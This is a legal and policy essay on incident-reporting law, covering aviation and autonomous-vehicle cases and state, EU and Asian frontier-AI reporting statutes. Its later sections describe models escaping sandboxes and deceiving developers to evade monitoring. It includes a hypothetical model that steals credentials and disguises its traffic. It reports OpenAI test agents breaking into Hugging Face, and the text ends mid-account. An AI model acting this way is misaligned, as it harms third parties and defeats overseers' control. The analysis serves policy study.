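In January 2024, days before the three-year 2021 agreement expired, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, objecting to its terms for choosing and overseeing an independent monitor.

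In May 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute. Boeing committed $1.1 billion to fines, compensation for the families, and compliance and safety work. It could also hire its own compliance consultant in place of an independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported. In November, O'Connor dismissed the charge but criticised the deal in his ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025).

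The victims' families had been fighting these agreements since 2021. The Justice Department had told a representative of the families in February 2020 that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and then negotiated the first deal without consulting them. O'Connor later found that the department had violated their legal right to confer, through legal error rather than bad faith. But the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the department from it. The same appeals court had called an earlier challenge premature in 2023. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained about these rulings in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026).

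The court also held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal at the families' request. In April 2026 the families asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Unless a court revives the prosecution, the charge can return only if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement.

Lawsuits over the crashes themselves have meanwhile continued. Families of the Ethiopian crash victims have found it easier to establish Boeing's responsibility for the crash than to establish that it lied. Boeing accepted civil liability in 2021, which left juries to decide only the damages. In August 2026 one jury awarded $29 million to the family of a single victim, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

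### Company liability and personal liability

Uber's executive was convicted, but the company signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2022, admitting that its staff had hidden the breach from the FTC. Its new management had disclosed the breach and helped prosecutors, much as Cruise did later. Boeing admitted a crime, but a jury acquitted the only individual the Justice Department charged. The department had decided against an independent monitor in 2021 because the concealment seemed to be the work of specific individuals, PubKGroup reported.

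The evidence partly explains the difference. Sullivan had testified to the FTC about encryption, approved further statements after learning they were wrong, and lied to his own chief executive. Forkner could plausibly say that others had withheld information from him. A company also has more reason to settle than an individual, because it can pay a fine and continue operating, while a person who admits the same facts may go to prison.

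If guilt depends on what the person filing a report knew, personal liability can therefore give a company a reason to keep that person uninformed. A manager who knowingly gets an uninformed colleague to file a false report can be guilty under the statute used against Sullivan, but prosecutors still have to prove what the manager knew. Requiring a senior executive to certify each incident report after making proper inquiries would help. Chief executives of public companies already do this for their companies' accounts.

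There is little direct evidence on whether the threat of prosecution makes companies report more. Cruise is a discouraging example, because it left the dragging out of its reports even though the crash came a year after the Sullivan verdict, in the same city, and several of the people who handled the reports were lawyers. Deterrence may have worked at other companies, but it would be hard to detect, because a report that an executive decided not to falsify looks like any other accurate report.

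The effect of this threat also depends on whether a company already has to answer to regulators. Sullivan was exposed to prosecution because the FTC was already investigating Uber and Uber had a duty to answer. An executive in that position now has a strong reason to tell the company's lawyers about a breach and to correct earlier statements. If an AI company is not under investigation and has no duty to report, a lawyer might reasonably advise it not to volunteer anything to a federal agency until the facts are certain.

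## Crash reporting for automated vehicles

In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies that make or run self-driving cars in the United States to report certain crashes, even when the companies are not under investigation. With five years of reports, the order is one of the best available tests of whether compulsory reporting of AI failures works.

### Which crashes count

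The order binds only the companies NHTSA has served with it. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), there were 106 of them in May 2026, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Private owners have no duty to report.

Reporting duties depend on how much of the driving the software does. A driver-assistance system ("Level 2"), such as Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer and control speed, but a human has to watch the road throughout. A self-driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as Waymo's, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. For both types, a crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a crash just because its software handed control back to the driver a moment before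 the collision.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle had to be towed | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage only | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car crashed alone or hit something |

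A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it collide. If everyone swerves in time to avoid a collision, no report is required. In 2026, NHTSA rejected a proposal to require reports of near-misses because of the extra work for companies.

The five days run from when the company has "notice", which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines very broadly. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. This is much clearer than California's SB 53, which leaves "discovering" undefined. The company has to report even if it has not verified the facts, so first reports are often incomplete. It must correct them when it learns something new, but it does not have to look for new information.

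On the form, the company reports the vehicle, the place, the road conditions, the damage and the worst injury, and describes the crash in writing. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a connected series of violations.

### How the order has changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. In 2023 it made some changes that the industry had wanted and wrote down several practices it already required informally, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The version in force since 16 June 2025 cut the reporting requirements much more. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the worst crashes. They no longer have to file an update when nothing has changed, or a monthly report when they have had no crashes. When several companies are responsible for the same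 car, usually only one has to report.

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the system, down from 31,319. Some of the cuts only removed paperwork, but others reduced the information NHTSA receives about crashes. Companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes in which a car had to be towed, unless they meet one of the other criteria. The same goes for crashes in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car and probably did no more than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA says reports of such minor collisions seldom gave it anything to act on. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports objected that the department should have been strengthening the programme instead of scaling it back.

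The Cruise case would have been slightly different under the current order, which requires fewer updates. The company's second incomplete report was a routine update that the current order would not have required.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. The reporting duty under the current version expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

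### What NHTSA and others do with the reports

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide what to investigate. In 2026 it moved an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, to find out whether the system detects when its cameras' visibility is poor and warns the driver in time. According to NHTSA (2026), the agency learned of the crashes behind the investigation from reports filed under the order or from the media.

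Reports can also lead to a recall. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in May 2024 over 22 incidents in which its cars had hit objects such as gates and chains or appeared to break traffic laws. Some of these incidents had been reported under the order. A year later Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars to fix the software. Most of the collisions were minor, and a rule that covered only injuries would have missed them. That is a good reason to keep collecting reports of small crashes in which the self-driving car hit something.

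It is often hard to tell how much the order contributed. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026 into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. Comma.ai is on the order's list of reporting companies, but crashes this serious would probably have attracted attention anyway.

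Journalists and researchers use the data to compare companies, which NHTSA did not design it for. The order does not collect mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) could give a crash count from the federal data, but the count means little without the distance the cars had driven. Fortune (2026) covered a comparison that put Tesla's robotaxis at four to eight times worse than human drivers. Such a figure requires an estimate of Tesla's mileage and a fair human baseline, since robotaxi companies must report scrapes that most human drivers would never report.

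Waymo publishes its own mileage. Fortune reported that over 127 million miles, its cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Tesla has reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for cars using its driver assistance, but in a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety claims. NHTSA could settle some of these arguments by requiring every company to report its mileage. It declined to do so in 2026, saying that the order is an early-warning system and that the agency can ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation.

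### Better monitoring means more reports

The crash counts depend partly on how well each company monitors its cars. Some cars send the manufacturer detailed data almost immediately after a crash. Others send little or nothing, and their manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good data may report more crashes than one with poor data for this reason alone.

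Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla files about 85 per cent of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert, a frequent critic of the company, accepts that this does not show that its cars are more dangerous, because Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance on than drivers of any other make. Tesla's cars are also unusually well connected, which helps the company detect crashes. A rival could legally report fewer crashes by collecting less data.

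Other faults in the data are easier to repair. Two companies may report the same crash with different details, and the duplicates are hard to match if the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Some companies have also classified driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this.

Nobody independently verifies the reports before NHTSA publishes them. The agency argues that checking them first would delay the warning. It compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints to find crashes that companies did not report. This works fairly well for cars because a serious crash on a public road usually leaves witnesses and a police file.

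### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the order. Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice of the crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

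In September, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of about 120 crash reports in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) and asked when the company had first received notice of each crash. The dates matter because a late report is not necessarily a violation. NHTSA also asked about two possible reasons for the delays. If a faulty part stopped a car from sending its data, Tesla may have had no notice until somebody complained. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software failed to flag it, Tesla has a much weaker defence, since the order counts information from any source and in any form as notice.

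NHTSA also suspected that some crashes were missing altogether. In its September letter, the agency told Tesla to list every reportable crash it had learned of from customers' claims but had not reported. In a revised letter in October, it instead asked how Tesla handled such claims. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency knew about from a newspaper article, and whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for more crashes.

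Tesla filed an initial response on 21 November. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could learn from how Tesla finds and investigates crashes. Sriram (2026) reported that by January 2026 Tesla was complaining that it had to answer several NHTSA investigations at once and that the volume of requests could affect the quality of its answers. NHTSA has announced no finding or penalty so far.

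The maximum penalty is large, equal to about 5,000 days of the daily fine. If NHTSA treated the roughly 120 reports as separate violations in one series, Tesla would reach that maximum once they were all six weeks overdue. In practice the agency settles for much less, such as the $1.5 million Cruise paid.

### Tesla's redacted reports

Tesla also withholds from the public most of what it reports. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Lambert found that Tesla redacts 99.9 per cent of its driver-assistance narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

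NHTSA still receives the full text, so these redactions are not misreporting, but they stop everyone else from checking it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. Lambert has been identifying fatal crashes by matching the city, vehicle and time in Tesla's reports with local news stories, which shows how much work it takes the public to recover a fact that NHTSA already has.

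NHTSA could do more to limit what companies keep secret in crash reports. It tells companies to claim confidentiality only for the specific details that are confidential, and its chief counsel can reject a claim. But any text a company claims is confidential stays secret until the chief counsel decides.

Tesla also used to redact its robotaxi crash narratives, and was the only self-driving operator to redact them completely. In May 2026 it released all 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the software was not at fault in most of them, so the secrecy had probably made Tesla look worse than necessary. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of the crashes.

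### Benavides v. Tesla

The most expensive case about Tesla's driver assistance came from a crash that happened two years before NHTSA issued the order, so the order did not cover it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

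Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted fault and settled with the plaintiffs separately.

Jurors also heard that Tesla had withheld data about the crash. Minutes after the impact, the car had sent the company a file of video and sensor readings. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have this data. After a hacker they hired recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car, Tesla acknowledged that it had had the data on its servers all along. The company said this was an honest mistake.

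In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, which made its share about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $242.6 million. Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 she refused both requests and left the damages intact.

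The award is about 160 times what Cruise paid NHTSA for its false reports, and well above the order's maximum penalty for a series of violations. It is the clearest counterexample to the claim that misreporting costs a company more than the failure itself.

The withheld data still mattered, though nobody can say how much of the award it explains. The jury found Tesla liable for a defective design and inadequate warnings, and did not award separate damages for the missing file. The recovered data helped the plaintiffs show what the car had detected before the crash and how it had responded. Hearing how the plaintiffs got the data may also have made jurors more willing to punish Tesla, which argued after the trial that this evidence had unfairly prejudiced them. If the hacker had found nothing, the plaintiffs would have had a weaker case about the crash and no story about concealment, so Tesla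 might have paid much less.

### Britain's offence of withholding safety information

Tesla faced no separate penalty for withholding the file. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes withholding such information a crime in some cases, at least when the information should have gone to the government.

Under the Act, a company must get government authorisation before it puts a self-driving car on the road and takes responsibility for how the car drives. Suppose a company's tests show that its car often fails to detect children in heavy rain, and the company leaves those results out of the safety information it has to provide. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company gave false or misleading information, or withheld required information, and that the information was relevant to the car's safety. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anybody meant to deceive the government.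 The company could defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence.

The maximum sentence for an individual is two years in prison. It rises to 14 years for an aggravated offence, where someone dies or is seriously injured in an incident connected with the risk the company misrepresented or hid. In the example, the higher maximum could apply if the car hit a child in heavy rain, but probably not if its brakes failed on a dry day.

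Individuals can also be liable for the offence, along with the company. They include the person the company must nominate to be responsible for the information it provides, and any senior manager who agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. Under US law, a company can protect itself by leaving the person who files a report uninformed. This problem is partly solved in Britain, where the company would have to explain why its checks had failed to get the facts to that person.

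These offences are not yet in force. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. No one has been prosecuted yet, so it is unclear how much checking a court would expect or whether the threat of prison makes managers disclose more.

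## Reporting laws for frontier AI developers

Three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois followed on 6 July. The EU's AI Act also imposes two reporting duties, one for general-purpose models and one for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

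The three state laws share most of their wording, so a gap in California's definitions is usually a gap in the other two too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together the laws amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
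|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations | Same, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The system's provider |
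| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
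| Clock starts | On discovery | On a determination, or on facts that support a reasonable belief | On facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the code, on awareness of the model's involvement | On awareness of the incident |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Same | Under the code, also the harm, cause and response | First report may be incomplete |
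| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | EU AI Office | National regulators, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

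### Which developers have to report

Under SB 53, a frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties. The main one is to publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk.

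The threshold is based on how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer that trains an equally capable model with less computing than the threshold has no duty to report incidents involving it, although the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), encourages such reports. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

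Legislators also narrowed the bill before passing it. To address opponents' concerns, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluded models below the computing threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's law, as finally amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also exempts universities doing academic research. Neither limit is likely to matter to a company whose chatbot has users in New York.

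### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report an event to California if it fits one of these descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
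3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers a physical injury as a result.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The first kind of incident leaves out most thefts of model weights. A foreign government could copy the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody got hurt. The legislature used broader wording in the same act's whistleblower chapter, which also counts thefts of weights that cause property damage.

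The second kind depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

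It is unclear how much harm makes an incident of this kind reportable. On a narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. A broader reading would include smaller harms from the same kind of danger, such as $10 million of damage from an unsupervised cyberattack that could have done far more. The text supports the broader reading in that it refers only to "harm" and sets no minimum. But a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm on the larger scale, so a company has a good argument that nothing smaller counts.

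Only the fourth kind requires no harm, so it is the most likely to cover a near-miss, but it does require deception. If a model leaves its sandbox through a network connection that an engineer forgot to close, and the developer's logs record everything it does, the model has probably not deceived anyone.

These limits fit badly with the law's purpose. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and that California still has to get enough information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right first step because AI changes too fast for detailed safety rules. That argument is reasonable for reporting laws in general, but weaker for SB 53, under which most reports would arrive only after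 someone had been injured.

### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois give them three. The reporting periods also start at different points, which could matter if an engineer learns on a Wednesday that a model has injured someone but the company's lawyers don't formally classify the event as a critical safety incident until the following Tuesday.

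In Illinois, the 72 hours would start on Wednesday if the engineer's information was enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred. New York's rule is less clear because New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours from either a "determination" that an incident has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A court would probably start the 72 hours on Wednesday there too, though a company might argue for Tuesday. Starting on Tuesday would let the company extend its deadline by delaying the determination, and would give the "reasonable belief" wording almost no effect.

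California's reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which could mean either day. The company's deadline would be no earlier than the Thursday two weeks after the engineer found out.

The 24-hour rule has a larger problem in all three states, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. A developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm. If an escaped model were interfering with a hospital's computers, the rule might not clearly apply until someone was injured, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

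### What a report contains, and who reads it

California's reporting form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. The state may ask for more, but the statute does not require developers to identify the cause, list the people affected, or explain what they have done to prevent a repeat. NHTSA's crash form is much more detailed.

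A developer also has to explain why the incident qualifies. A company that is unsure will want to settle that legal question before it files, whereas carmakers must report to NHTSA even if they have not verified the facts.

Members of the public can report incidents too, so someone whose computers were attacked by an AI agent could tell the state directly. California's emergency agency, Cal OES, takes reports from developers and the public through a confidential portal on its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

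States differ in who first receives incident reports. In California, reports go to the state's emergency agency, which cannot fine anyone under SB 53. In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them to the attorney general. Illinois developers report to the emergency agency and the attorney general at the same time, and Levi and colleagues note that only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois act. Wei and Heim found that the prospect of a fine discourages frank reports, which is a reason to prefer California's arrangement. The advantage is modest because California's agency can pass reports to other state agencies.

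Like California, New York and Illinois exempt the reports from public-records requests and produce anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. The summaries may contain very little because few companies are involved and the definition of an incident is narrow.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

Large frontier developers must also send California a summary of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York and Illinois, the agency must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

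This duty covers a risk that is mostly outside the incident rules. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, for example to write code, and those models could circumvent the company's oversight without injuring anyone. The statute requires a developer's framework to address this risk.

But the duty is to summarise an assessment, not to list incidents. If a model escaped its sandbox, one developer might describe the escape in its next summary and explain what changes it had made, while another might describe its testing programme in general terms and conclude that the risk was low. The second summary would be lawful unless omitting the escape made it materially misleading.

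### What a false or late report costs

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their published frameworks. On its face, the ban covers confidential reports to the state, because it is not limited to public statements.

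A violation of SB 53's ban on false statements would be easier to prove than a federal false-statement charge, because California would not have to show that anyone knew the statement was false. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless company could still lose. The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk, or the framework. If a developer lied about a small data theft, the state would have to show that the lie concerned one of these subjects.

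An early dispute shows that a framework can be hard to enforce. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". Because developers write their own frameworks, vague wording can help them defend both their conduct and their statements about it.

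All frontier developers in California must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53's penalty applies only to large ones. The law firm O'Melveny reads the penalty provision the same way. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could therefore hide a fatal incident without risking a penalty under SB 53, although the state might use other laws against it. New York and Illinois also limit their penalties to large developers.

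SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies subject to it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 17 and a half hours. Unlike NHTSA's rules, SB 53 does not treat each day of delay as a separate violation. At NHTSA's rate of $27,874 a day, the fine for one late crash report passes $1 million after 36 days. A California court can consider a violation's severity, but a developer that has missed its deadline has little financial reason to report this week rather than next month.

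Illinois has gone further than the other states in checking what developers tell it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. The audit covers compliance with "this Section", which deals with frameworks, internal-risk summaries and misleading statements, but the duty to report incidents is in the next section. An auditor would examine how a developer identifies incidents, because the developer's framework has to explain this, but would not necessarily check whether the developer had reported every incident it found.

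### The EU's two duties

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's and has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

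Article 73 of the AI Act applies this definition to high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure.

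The EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms both dates. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, so its start date is debatable, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply.

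The same amendments changed who receives some reports. National regulators normally oversee high-risk systems, but the EU's AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office's new powers include receiving serious-incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets the reporting duty for general-purpose models, and the EU has not postponed it. The duty covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay".

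The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The report should describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the developer's response. If the incident continues, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

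The AI Office could learn far more from such a report than California could from its four items, and the possible fine is much larger. A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion.

### China and South Korea

China requires reports of cybersecurity incidents as well as illegal content. Since November 2025, organisations that run computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within four hours in most cases and one hour for critical infrastructure. Incidents must be reported if they do enough damage, such as leaking more than a million people's personal data, whether a person or an AI agent caused them.

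South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

### Stolen credentials and no injuries

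Suppose that in January 2027, when all three state laws are in force, a large developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model finds a stranger's password online, uses it to enter their cloud storage, and copies a few thousand customer records. Nobody is hurt, and an engineer shuts the model down the next morning after reading the logs.

The developer probably doesn't have to report this in California, New York or Illinois. The first kind of critical safety incident covers theft of the developer's own model, and the third requires an injury. The second might apply on the broad reading of "harm", since the model carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but the developer would argue that copying a few thousand records is far from a catastrophe. California officials seem likely to agree. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency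 agency, told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold".

The answer could change if the model had disguised its traffic as a routine software update to avoid the developer's monitoring. That is deception against the developer, so the fourth kind might apply. The exception for evaluations would not cover a test the company had designed to measure hacking, but it probably would cover one designed to see whether the model would evade monitoring, even though the model had broken into a real person's account.

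The state would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk". It could argue that a model able to steal credentials and hide the theft might later attack something far more important. The developer could reply that the model used a password someone had left online, as many simpler programs could. If the event qualified, the developer would have 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. Otherwise, it might appear in the next quarterly summary, if the developer chose to assess what it implied about catastrophic risk.

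Earlier bills in California and New York were broader. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025 both covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Neither required an injury. The invented event might have qualified under either, though the developer could still have disputed the increase in risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53, considers the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

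China's cybersecurity rules would probably not require a report even from a Chinese developer, because a few thousand records is far below the threshold for personal data leaks. South Korea would not require a separate report either, though the developer's monitoring system should record the event.

The EU is the most likely to require a report. Article 73 would not apply, because an unreleased model in a company's own tests is not a high-risk system on the market. Article 55 might apply, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and copying customers' records could breach the laws that protect it. The event also resembles a cybersecurity breach, which signatories to the code must report within five days if it is serious enough.

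The developer's best defence would be that it had not released the model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The AI Office could answer that the code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development. The office's argument would be stronger if the developer were testing a new version of a model that it already sold in Europe. In that situation, a signatory would be wise to report within five days, while a developer that had not signed would have to decide for itself how much delay was "undue".

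## The AI model escapes of 2026 and the reports nobody had to make

In the invented case, an engineer shut the model down the next morning. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to notice that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which required them to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox with no internet access.

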